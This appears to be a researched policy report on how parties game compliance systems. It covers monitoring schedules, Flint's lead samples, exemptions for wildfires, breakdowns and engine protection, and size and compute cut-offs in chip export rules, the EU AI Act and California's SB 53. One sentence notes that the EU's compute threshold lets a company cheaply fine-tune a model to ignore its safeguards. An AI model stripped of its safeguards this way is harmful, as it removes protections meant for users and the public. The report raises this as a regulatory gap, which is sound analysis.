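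It is less clear who was responsible. Factories do not usually see last month's readings, and many separate companies would struggle to coordinate. Local governments do see the readings, and they face penalties if their area fails. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked residents to cut driving and energy use, and found that officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which accounts for only about 100 warnings. The largest gaps also tended to be in counties with many wood-products plants, which run at about 60 per cent of capacity and so can change their schedules more easily than power stations.

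The warnings presumably did some good on the days they covered, but officials then did harm by treating those days as typical of the other five.

A second test gave less clear results. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared modelled pollution on days when monitors were on with days when they were off, at 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. At sites sampled every third day, pollution was about 9 per cent higher when the monitor was off. Zou had found no significant gap at such sites overall, only at those far from a daily monitor. At sites sampled every sixth day, where Zou's effect was strongest, the evaluation's result was inconclusive.

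The inspectors' pollution estimates came from a model built partly on ground readings. The model might therefore behave differently on days without readings, which makes the 9 per cent figure less convincing than Zou's satellite comparison. The inspectors also found sites where the air was cleaner with the monitor off, and stressed that they had not shown misconduct at any site. Industry representatives had told EPA that tracking the monitors would not be worth the effort for a factory. EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the inspectors' findings, but it did not share those analyses.

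Even a small bias can change whether a site near the limit passes. The inspectors found 173 sites where the air was worse on average when the monitor was off. At 31 of them, adjusting for the difference would have changed a pass under the 2024 yearly limit to a failure.

### Two samples in Flint

In 2014 Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River without adding chemicals to stop the water corroding lead pipes. Federal rules required the city to test taps in the homes most at risk. If more than 10 per cent of samples contained more than 15 parts per billion of lead (a 90th percentile above 15), the city would have to warn residents and treat the water, and might have to replace pipes.

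Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) lists them all, and eight (11.3 per cent) are above 15 ppb. State officials then told the city to remove two samples, at 104 and 20 ppb, which left six out of 69 (8.7 per cent) above 15 ppb. Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* puts the 90th percentile at almost 19 ppb before the removal and 12 ppb after it. The official figure, in the City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), was 11 ppb.

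The method of calculating a percentile could have changed the outcome. According to Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015), removing only one high sample would have left the 90th percentile at 15.5 ppb, still above the trigger. That figure is the midpoint between readings of 13 and 18 ppb. But the rule as the city described it required more than 10 per cent of samples to be high, and seven out of 70 is exactly 10 per cent, so on a simple count, removing one sample would have been enough to avoid the trigger.

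Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015) gives the state's reason for each exclusion. The state excluded the 104 ppb sample because it came from a house with a water filter, and the 20 ppb sample because it came from a business when the rules called for homes. The head of the state's environment department said laboratory staff had simply dropped a test that did not meet the protocol.

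Filtered homes are excluded because a filter can make a reading too low, so there is little reason to discard a high reading from one. Elin Betanzo, a former EPA drinking water official, argued that high results should count even if they come from a site outside the intended pool. An EPA official had told the state much the same in a February 2015 email, writing that recent high results from the city "still have to be included" in the calculation. Flint Water Study (2015), the Virginia Tech project that investigated the water, published the email.

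The explanation would be stronger if officials had applied the eligibility rules to all 71 samples. The city later admitted that it did not know which homes had lead pipes, so many of the low readings may also have come from homes that did not qualify. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician at EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that some of the samples below 15 ppb might also have come from businesses or homes with filters. The city had also told residents to run their taps for five minutes, which can wash lead out of the pipes, before letting the water stand for six hours and taking a sample.

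Virginia Tech's researchers and local residents collected 271 samples of their own. Almost 17 per cent exceeded 15 ppb, and the 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb. The households were volunteers and may not have been typical, but the researchers had no pipe records to identify the worst homes.

Other water systems besides Flint's also reported doubtful lead figures. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes a study by Tihitina Andarge and colleagues of reports from 2011 to 2020. Before 2016, about 3 per cent of medium-sized water systems and 0.5 per cent of small ones reported lead levels exactly at a federal threshold, where a slightly higher figure would have brought extra duties. Laboratories and suppliers round figures for ordinary reasons, so the economists developed a method to separate normal rounding from clustering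 at the threshold. The clusters almost disappeared after Flint brought national scrutiny, which suggests that many were not the result of normal rounding, though the economists do not allege deliberate fraud.

### Remedies

A sampling plan fixed in advance makes it harder to add or remove samples once the results are in. The revised coliform rule required suppliers to have a written plan by April 2016 listing every sampling site and the collection schedule, according to the guide *Revised Total Coliform Rule*. State officials can review the plan and require changes. In Flint, if officials had checked a list of eligible taps before sampling began, there would have been no reason to exclude two samples afterwards.

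The revision also abolished the monthly maximum for coliforms in general, so there is no longer a violation to avoid by diluting the percentage of positive samples (EPA, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, 2013). The limit now applies to *E. coli*, a more reliable sign of faecal contamination (State of Oregon, *EPA Revised Total Coliform Rule*).

For air monitoring, Zou considered random sampling days. These would be difficult to arrange at short notice, because each filter needs a site visit and laboratory work. Officials could draw up a random calendar for the year and keep it confidential, but local governments would need to know the dates, and they are among the parties Zou suspects of gaming the schedule. EPA stopped posting its calendar in December 2024 but still gives it to state and local agencies, so the change will do little about any gaming by those agencies. As long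 as the schedule stays regular, anyone who knows one monitoring day can also work out the later ones.

Continuous monitors miss far fewer hours, and cost is no longer much of a reason to avoid them. The EPA Office of Inspector General put the average yearly cost, including installation, at $22,456 for a continuous particle monitor and $41,151 for a filter-based one. The share of sites that sample only on some days fell from 58 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2023.

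Continuous data can give polluters a new way to game compliance if they see the readings as they arrive. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby monitor at five-minute intervals, and a news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

Continuous monitors also go offline, and an agency can schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air. The inspectors found pollution about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were off. In a 2022 analysis, EPA found no such tendency across the network, but 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites had more missing data on high-pollution days than on others. Agencies generally need to report only 75 per cent of scheduled samples. Auditors can check very few of the gaps. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air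 agency, EPA examined about 20 data points in detail, while the agency would have entered about 446,000 for fine particles alone over three years.

A simpler approach is to count a missing measurement against the party that should have taken it. Under the revised coliform rule, a supplier whose water tests positive for *E. coli* and who then misses a required repeat sample has exceeded the limit. EPA can also fill gaps in the data from some air monitoring sites with the highest value the site reported. Both rules will sometimes penalise an honest operator with a broken instrument, but they remove the advantage of skipping a measurement.

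OSHA shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after an inspector has a reading high enough for a citation. Hewett notes that, for asbestos, the agency told employers who thought a reading was unrepresentative to produce valid measurements for the same worker from the past year, showing that random variation would only rarely take exposure above the limit. An inspector could not collect such a record in a one-day visit, but an employer could if it started measuring before the inspection.

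## What happens when a limit excuses exceptional events, breakdowns or hardship?

An escape clause lets a company or a state accept that a reading is accurate and still argue that it should not count. By contrast, an employer who disputes an asbestos reading has to argue that it misrepresents the worker's usual exposure. Examples of escape clauses include three American ones and one European one, which cover wildfire smoke, broken equipment, engines at risk of damage, and factories said to lack the technology to comply.

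### Wildfire smoke

In spring 1998, smoke from fires in Mexico's Yucatán peninsula drifted north, and around that time Oklahoma City exceeded its air pollution limits. State officials said the cause was natural and asked EPA to disregard the readings, but EPA refused. According to an investigation by the news organisation MuckRock and two partners, the refusal set off a long campaign by Oklahoma's senator Jim Inhofe. In 2005 Congress wrote an exception for exceptional events into the Clean Air Act.

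Judge White (2025) explained in *Sierra Club v. EPA* that an exceptional event must affect air quality and must not be "reasonably controllable or preventable". It must also be either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur at the same place, and EPA must agree that it qualifies. According to NACAA, the Act excludes stagnant air, heat, lack of rain and pollution from a plant that is breaking its own limits. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on exhaust and other fumes, so without those exclusions a state could blame a hot, still week for pollution from its own traffic.

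Under the procedure in EPA's *Exceptional Events Rule* (2024), a state, local or tribal air agency can ask EPA to exclude readings affected by an exceptional event, but a company cannot. The agency notifies EPA and flags the readings in the national database, which does not by itself change any official figure. It then submits a demonstration, a technical case that can run to hundreds of pages. The demonstration must describe the event, show a "clear causal relationship" between the event and the exceedance, compare the reading with others from the same monitor, and show that nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented the event. The public can comment. EPA weighs the evidence case by case and aims to decide within 12 months. EPA must exclude the readings if it finds the demonstration satisfactory.

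EPA's *Treatment of Data Influenced by Exceptional Events* (2016) set the current test by relaxing an earlier one, under which a state had to show that there would have been no exceedance "but for" the event. Suppose local pollution alone would have produced 0.072 ppm of ozone, against a level of 0.070, and smoke raised the reading to 0.080. The state would have failed the old test because the area would have exceeded the level without the smoke. It might pass the new one, which requires only the clear causal relationship. An exclusion removes the whole reading, including the part from local traffic and industry.

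In the 2016 revision, EPA also helped the states by confirming that natural events can recur often and still count as exceptional, and by dropping most filing deadlines.

The best figures on flagging come from before Congress acted, when EPA excused events under its own policies. Schmidt (2006), in *Analyses of Event-Flagged Criteria Pollutant Data*, an internal EPA memo, counted 3,712 flagged readings of fine particles between 1999 and 2004, or about 0.44 per cent of the total. The share of monitoring sites with flags was much higher, at about 30 per cent (more than 400 of 1,362), because one flagged reading was enough to count a site. Over the six years, several north-eastern states flagged only smoke from one group of fires in Quebec in July 2002.

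EPA had agreed to exclude only 505 of the flagged readings, or 14 per cent. It had seldom refused the others; in most cases the state had never sent the supporting documents, often because the reading did not affect whether the area met the limit. States and EPA offices were also inconsistent. Fireworks produce very high readings on 4 July, yet states flagged only five of the 20 highest. One EPA regional office accepted a fireworks flag and another rejected one.

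The exclusions had little effect at most sites but a very large effect at a few. Across the 176 sites with excluded readings, they lowered the figure that officials compare with the daily standard by a median of 1 microgram per cubic metre and a maximum of 141. Five sites met the standards only because EPA had excluded readings, but this did not change the status of any area, because in each case another monitor nearby had a higher result.

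More recent counts are harder to compare. By September 2022, EPA had accepted 26 demonstrations for wildfires between 2013 and 2020, according to *Wildfire Smoke*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. MuckRock counted events of every type rather than demonstrations. It found that agencies had flagged almost 700 since 2016 and that EPA had adjusted the data for 139 of them, in more than 70 counties. Agencies submitted 19 wildfire events in 2016 and 65 in 2020. Some of that rise reflects changes in fire activity, since GAO found no demonstrations for 2019, a quiet fire year.

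Exclusions now decide outcomes that they did not decide in Schmidt's data. MuckRock estimated that more than 21 million people live in areas where an adjustment let officials report that the air met national standards or was cleaner than it actually was. One likely reason is that the limits on fine particles have fallen since Schmidt's period, from 65 micrograms to 35 for the daily standard and from 15 to 9 for the yearly one. More areas are therefore close enough to a limit that a few smoky days can decide the result. EPA also discourages agencies from applying for exclusions unless a regulatory decision depends on the readings, so a small number of exclusions can have a large effect.

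### Detroit's ozone

Detroit's status under the ozone standard has depended on a few days. Officials judge an area against the standard by taking the fourth-highest daily reading (the day's highest 8-hour average) in each year and averaging it over three years, so the three worst days of each year already do not count. Detroit missed a deadline to meet the standard in August 2021. Michigan then applied for attainment, the official status of an area that meets a standard, using data from 2019 to 2021. While EPA was considering the application, ozone exceeded the standard's level on 24 and 25 June 2022, which Michigan attributed to smoke from Canadian wildfires. EPA excluded both days and moved Detroit to attainment in May 2023.

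The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. E&E News' *Court backs EPA’s use of compliance waiver for Detroit smog* calls this a rare legal challenge to the clause. The group pointed out that on the two days, ozone, fine particles and carbon monoxide were less than one standard deviation above normal on a screening test that Michigan had used. Brown carbon, a marker of wood smoke, had peaked the day before. EPA replied that a cold front had drawn smoke in behind it on 23 June, that the smoke had then sunk to the ground, and that the weather did not favour ozone forming from local emissions.

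White's court upheld the exclusion in December 2025. The judges asked whether EPA had considered the contrary evidence and given a reasonable explanation, but did not decide for themselves whether smoke had caused the exceedances. US courts give agencies a great deal of latitude on scientific questions. Because EPA weighs the evidence case by case and courts then defer to its judgment, an opponent has little chance of overturning an exclusion once EPA has explained it.

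The Sierra Club won on a separate point. According to EPA (2026), the court held that a state must have met all the requirements that apply to an area before the area can change status. Michigan had never submitted the additional controls on volatile organic compounds (vapours that help form ozone) that became due after the missed deadline, so the court cancelled Detroit's new status.

EPA then had to decide whether the area had met its next deadline, in August 2024, and the summer of 2023 had also been smoky. According to *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026), a report from the AI-assisted news site Headwaters Wire, Michigan asked EPA in February 2026 to exclude two days at one monitor and four at another, EPA agreed within five weeks, and in November it ruled that Detroit had met the standard on time. An area that misses its deadline moves into a stricter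 class, so the exclusions spared Detroit further controls. If the four excluded days were the second monitor's worst of 2023, that monitor's official result for the year is its eighth-highest reading.

Commenters objected that local sources had produced most of the ozone and that Michigan had waited two and a half years to apply. EPA answered that the evidence as a whole showed a clear causal relationship and that Michigan had filed within three months of the court's ruling. The answer about timing is reasonable, since the 2023 readings mattered less while Detroit had its clean status, but it also allows a state to wait until it sees which days it needs to exclude.

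### Fairness to the state and harm to residents

EPA's *Powering the Great American Comeback Fact Sheet* (2025) defends the clause by arguing that states often cannot prevent such pollution and that counting it against them can be unfair. This is persuasive for Detroit, which has no influence over Canadian forestry. If smoke counted, Michigan's factories might have to pay for controls because of a fire a thousand miles away.

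The smoke harmed the people who breathed it just as much whether or not the state was to blame. GAO cites an EPA estimate that wildfires contributed about 30 per cent of the fine particles that US sources emitted directly in 2017. Such particles can cause heart failure and death. An EPA spokesperson acknowledged to MuckRock that when pollution is beyond an agency's control, "people still are breathing the polluted air".

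Regulators can excuse a state without treating its air as clean. The Clean Air Act requires states to protect public health whatever the source of the pollution, and to put all readings in a public database. But a resident who checks whether the city meets the standard will see the result after exclusions. EPA could also publish the result with all readings included to describe the air, and use the result after exclusions only to judge the state.

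The fairness argument also leaves open how much a state should cut its own pollution. If harm is proportional to the total dose, removing a microgram of diesel soot prevents as much illness in a smoky year as in a clear one. Local sources are also the ones a state can control. But a rule that made each city offset all its smoke could require cuts that no local industry could afford, when better forest management might achieve the same benefit for less money.

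Under existing rules, an area with three or more similar events in three years must have a mitigation plan, but it does not have to offset the excluded pollution. The plan covers public warnings, a search for measures that would reduce the harm, and periodic reviews. By April 2022, 15 areas in four western states needed a plan for wildfires.

Nathan Richardson, Matthew Wibbenmeyer and Alan Krupnick write in Resources for the Future's *The Wildfire Emissions Protection Act May Have Unintended Consequences* that EPA has generally accepted wildfires as exceptional without asking whether anyone could have prevented them. They propose requiring a state to adopt fire-management policies, including prescribed burns (planned fires that use up fuel), before it can have wildfire smoke excluded. This would leave the state responsible for the smoke it can influence, though it would do little about smoke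 from abroad.

Lawmakers and EPA are moving to make exclusions easier. EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2016 rule, and later said it expected to finish in 2026. In June 2026, while the revision was still under way, it released mapping and modelling tools to speed up demonstrations (EPA, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in April to treat prescribed fires as exceptional events (Heller, 2026, *Bill to ease clean air rules for prescribed fire clears House*). The Senate passed its own version unanimously in September. Under the Senate bill, a state would need less proof that a prescribed burn caused an exceedance, and an application would succeed automatically if EPA did not act within a year.

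The case for prescribed burns is good because they can prevent much larger fires. Automatic approval is harder to defend, because a staff shortage at EPA would be enough to exclude a reading. Resources for the Future's researchers also worry about the South, where landowners already burn widely and the bill might worsen air quality without preventing many catastrophic fires.

### Start-up, shutdown and malfunction

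Factories and refineries can emit far more than usual when equipment is starting, stopping or failing. Some pollution controls do not work until they are hot, and operators sometimes have to burn off gas quickly to prevent an explosion. Until 2008, EPA's general rules on toxic air pollutants suspended the limits during these periods. The rules defined a malfunction as a "sudden, infrequent, and not reasonably preventable" failure and excluded breakdowns caused by poor maintenance. However, usually only the plant's operator had the evidence to tell the two apart.

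The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down that exemption in 2008, in an earlier case also called *Sierra Club v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act defines an emission standard as one that limits pollution "on a continuous basis", and the court held that a limit with gaps for breakdowns is not continuous. EPA has since rewritten many of its toxic-pollutant rules so that some standard applies at all times, sometimes with separate operating requirements for start-up and shutdown.

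EPA also tried a milder clause, the affirmative defence. A breakdown still counts as a violation, but a company pays no financial penalty if it proves it could not have avoided the breakdown. In 2014, in *NRDC v. EPA*, the same court struck down such a defence in the rules for cement plants, because Congress had given judges, rather than EPA, the power to decide penalties in private lawsuits.

State plans for meeting the air standards contain similar clauses, and courts have been more lenient about these. In 2015 EPA ordered 36 states to remove theirs. The D.C. Circuit overturned much of that order in March 2024, ruling that EPA had not shown why continuous limits were necessary or appropriate in those plans. It left in place the parts aimed at clauses that stop courts from granting particular remedies. In September 2025 the court also cancelled EPA's removal of an emergency defence from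 federal operating permit rules. EPA can therefore require continuous limits for toxic pollutants, but for state plans it needs a fuller justification than it gave in 2015.

Texas has unusually detailed records because it requires operators to report large unplanned releases, normally within 24 hours. The operator estimates the amount, states the cause and can claim an affirmative defence. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, counted 24,839 reported breakdown and maintenance events between 2011 and 2016, and found that the state had imposed penalties for 588, or 2.4 per cent. That rate suggests that an operator with an ordinary breakdown had little reason to expect a fine, but it doesn't prove that officials excused serious violations, since many of the releases were small.

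Nikolaos Zirogiannis, Alex Hollingsworth and David Konisky used the same state's records in *Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities* (2018). They found that the largest 5 per cent of events accounted for most of the excess pollution, and a small group of plants for the great majority of it. They put the damage to health in Texas at about $150 million a year. In a 2021 study, they estimated that excess emissions killed about 35 elderly Texans a year.

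Both results rely on the companies' own estimates of their releases. The damage figure also comes from a model, and 35 deaths are hard to detect in a state where more than 100,000 older people die each year. The finding that pollution is concentrated in a few events is more reliable, because only very large reporting errors could reverse it. This concentration also makes a blanket exemption hard to justify, since regulators could excuse most breakdowns with little harm to health and still investigate the large ones.

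### Engine protection in European cars

A defeat device is a part or software that makes a vehicle's emission controls less effective in normal use. The European Union banned such devices in a 2007 regulation, but allowed them where the need for one "is justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation. Manufacturers first decided whether this exemption applied when they designed the software. National authorities approved each model, but until 2016 manufacturers did not have to fully disclose to them the strategies that altered emissions.

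Many diesel cars had a "thermal window", a range of outside temperatures in which their emission controls worked fully. These controls fed some exhaust gas back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In the Volkswagen cars that reached the EU's Court of Justice, the system worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below 1,000 metres. Average annual temperatures in Germany and Austria are well below 15 degrees. Volkswagen argued that recirculating exhaust in colder air left deposits that could damage the engine.

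In December 2020 the court ruled that preventing wear and clogging did not count as protection against damage. It accepted only sudden and immediate risks that create a specific danger while somebody is driving. In July 2022, in three Austrian cases on thermal windows, it added that a device is needed only if, when the authority approves the model, no other technical solution could avoid that risk.

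The judges also ruled that even a device that met those conditions would be unlawful if, in normal driving, it had to operate for most of the year. Otherwise the exception would apply more often than the prohibition and would defeat the aim of limiting nitrogen oxides. Outsiders can check this without engineering evidence by comparing the software's temperature range with weather records, whereas they would need the manufacturer's own data to dispute a claim about deposits in a valve.

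The ruling came after manufacturers had been selling such cars for more than a decade. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating, estimated in 2023 that more than 10 million diesel cars on European roads had emissions high enough to suggest a prohibited device. Poor design or maintenance can also cause high emissions, so they are not proof of one. In the same year, Germany's highest civil court decided that buyers of affected cars could claim between 5 and 15 per cent of the purchase price. People who lived beside busy roads receive no compensation for the additional pollution.

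### Presidential exemptions from air-toxics rules

Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has allowed the president to exempt an industrial plant from a limit on toxic air pollutants for up to two years. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit "is not available" and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. The president may renew the exemption any number of times, for up to two years each time, and must report each exemption and renewal to Congress. No president used the power before 2025.

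In March 2025 EPA invited companies to email requests for exemptions by the end of the month. President Trump issued the first exemptions in April, for coal-fired power stations belonging to 47 companies. Further proclamations that year covered chemical plants, medical equipment sterilisers, iron ore processors, copper smelters and coke ovens. By the end of 2025 more than 150 plants had exemptions.

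The technology was probably available in at least some of these cases. When EPA tightened the limits for coal plants in 2024, it found that most plants already met the new limit on soot, which is a proxy for toxic metals. Some of the rules did set short deadlines, and the administration can argue that "available" should also depend on whether a plant can buy and install equipment in time without closing. That argument needs evidence about each plant, but the proclamations gave the same brief finding for a whole list of plants.

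Environmental groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025 and later challenged other exemptions. Besides disputing the facts, they must contend with *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion granted by a statute. The groups therefore have to argue that the two findings are legal conditions courts can enforce, rather than matters for the president's judgement.

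Exempted plants must still meet the older limits, so pollution need not rise, but the delay in reducing it can do substantial harm. EPA had expected its 2024 rule to cut commercial sterilisers' emissions of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, by about 90 per cent.

### Which features went with frequent use

| Clause | Who applies it first | Time limit | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional events | A state asks, EPA decides | The days of the event, usually with no filing deadline | Data adjusted for 139 of almost 700 flagged events since 2016 |
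| Breakdowns, Texas | The operator reports and claims | The length of the breakdown | 24,839 reported events in six years |
| Engine protection, EU | The manufacturer, in its software | None | Most of the year in affected cars |
| Presidential exemption, US | The president, usually at a company's request | Two years, renewable | More than 150 plants in 2025, none before |

Frequent use of an exemption is most clearly linked to self-declaration. Texan operators and European carmakers applied the clause themselves, and an official might review the claim later or not at all. A state that wants smoke-affected data excluded has to prove its case first, and that work discourages weak or pointless claims. The numbers alone do not prove this explanation, because breakdowns may be more common than large fires, and a count of plants is not comparable with a count of days.

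Vague wording made each clause easier to stretch, but how far it stretched depended on who interpreted it. "Protecting the engine" covered routine wear until the Court of Justice narrowed its meaning. The conditions for a presidential exemption are stricter on paper than those for smoke, yet the number of exempted plants rose from zero to more than 150 in a year. The president had become more willing to make the required findings, while the wording stayed the same.

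The same case suggests that a time limit gives little protection if the decision-maker can renew the exemption without new evidence. For the engine clause, however, the lack of a time limit was central, and the court in effect set one by ruling out devices that operate for most of the year.

None of the four clauses requires the party that benefits to make up for the additional pollution later, whereas a European carmaker must make up for a bad year under the three-year average. The clauses therefore provide no evidence of how much such a duty would reduce their use. But a refinery that had to offset each large release would have a reason to prevent the next breakdown even if the state never fined it.

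## What happens when parties below a size or computing cut-off are exempt?

A size exemption applies for as long as a party stays small, whatever else it does, unlike an escape clause for smoke or breakdowns, which applies only during the event. AI laws rely heavily on such size exemptions. They exclude developers that train models with less than a set amount of computing power, and some American laws also set lighter requirements for developers with modest revenue.

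### Fixed costs and shrinking firms

The economic case for exempting small parties is that many compliance costs are fixed. A safety plan or a compliance officer costs a small firm almost as much as a large one, but regulating the small firm usually prevents less harm because it does less harm to begin with. William Brock and David Evans developed this argument in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985).

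Exempting small firms can avoid compliance costs that outweigh the harm prevented, but it can also lead larger firms to cut production to qualify. Suppose a rule costs every firm $100,000 a year and prevents $2 of harm for each unit a firm makes. Regulating a firm is worthwhile only if it makes more than 50,000 units, so the regulator exempts firms at or below that size. But if firms earn a profit of $3 a unit, one that would have made 60,000 units earns more by stopping at 50,000, because it gives up $30,000 of profit and saves $100,000 in compliance costs. The same is true of any firm that would have made between 50,000 and about 83,000 units. These firms all cut production to 50,000 units, and the rule prevents none of the harm from the units they still make.

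Louis Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) adds that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. Surprisingly, he also finds that higher compliance costs do not always justify a higher cut-off, and that firms' incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. It can be too weak because a firm that shrinks benefits from lower compliance costs but has no reason to consider the harm the public avoids when it produces less.

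Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen measured the effect of a size cut-off in France in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff, applied only to firms with 50 or more employees. In data from 1995 to 2007, there were fewer than half as many manufacturing firms with 50 employees as with 49. The economists estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. The drop at 50 employees is visible in a simple count of firms, but the GDP figures depend on a model and are much less certain.

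### Chips that fit under the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train AI. The rule covered only chips that reached both a cut-off for processing speed and one for the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, exchanging data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It also made the H800, a similar version of its next chip, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

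A year later the US government dropped the test for data exchange, so the rule now restricted both chips. A chip's score under the new rule was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more was restricted. Controls started at 1,600 for chips with high performance per square millimetre, and at 2,400 for those with moderate performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was in the moderate group and scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 cut-off.

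The revised limit still had an effect, since Nvidia's H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed at the arithmetic common in training. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which helps a trained model produce answers, and the rule did not measure memory speed. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed within months to grant licences. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case approval of the much faster H200. By then Nvidia's access to the market depended more on the government's willingness to approve sales than on the design of the chips.

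### The European cut-off

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the fuller duties for systemic-risk models still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

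A provider that wants to escape the presumption therefore has to persuade an official, as a state does when it wants smoke-affected readings excluded. California considered a weaker arrangement in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version contained a "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer largely exempt its own model by determining that it lacked hazardous abilities. Amendments described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* removed this exemption. The Texan breakdown claims and the European engine clause suggest that removing it was wise, since parties that apply an exemption to themselves tend to use it often.

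The AI Act has several exemptions that do not depend on size. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, models developed and used solely for scientific research, or research and testing before a model goes on the market. Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which is sensible because a provider cannot recall a model that anyone can download.

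Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, such a company generally becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a further 10²⁵. Most adaptations use far less, so the rule exempts thousands of small businesses, but it also exempts a company that uses little computing to train a model to ignore its safeguards.

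The Act also gives older models more time. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but a model already on the market by then has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Broadly, the new model must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known features that would make it more dangerous. Its developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code normally calls for. A more capable model should fail this comparison, so it is hard for a developer to reach dangerous capabilities through a series of small, unexamined improvements, provided that the benchmarks measure those capabilities.

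### California's two tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text, available in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two cut-offs. One defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European number. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

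The second cut-off is revenue. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer, with further duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it (a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this duty). It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue.

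Lawmakers first set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They raised it to $500 million in September 2025 to answer the bill's opponents. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists other concessions from the same period: dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, excluding models below the compute threshold, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

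Fixed compliance costs do little to justify the revenue test at this scale. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips may do it for less, but a company that can pay that much can probably afford to write a safety framework. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a startup with billions from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and owe only the lighter duties.

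The two laws differ most in how they treat models that the number misclassifies.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless model above the cut-off | The provider can ask the Commission to lift the fuller duties | The law covers it |
| A dangerous model below the cut-off | The Commission can designate it | The law does not cover it |
| A company that modifies another's model | It becomes a provider if it adds more than a third of the original computing | It becomes a frontier developer only if it uses about 10²⁶ operations itself |
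| Changing the cut-off | The Commission can amend it | The legislature must pass a new law |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. The department must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Compute fits these criteria better than capability because a developer plans its compute before training and learns what the model can do only afterwards.

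*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, says California's SB 53 "has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version with a test based on training cost, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois passed SB 315. OpenAI has backed both laws, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes their requirements as stronger than California's.

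### What training compute misses

A cut-off in training compute assumes that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. This holds well enough among models of the same age, but the relationship weakens as developers learn to get more capability from less compute.

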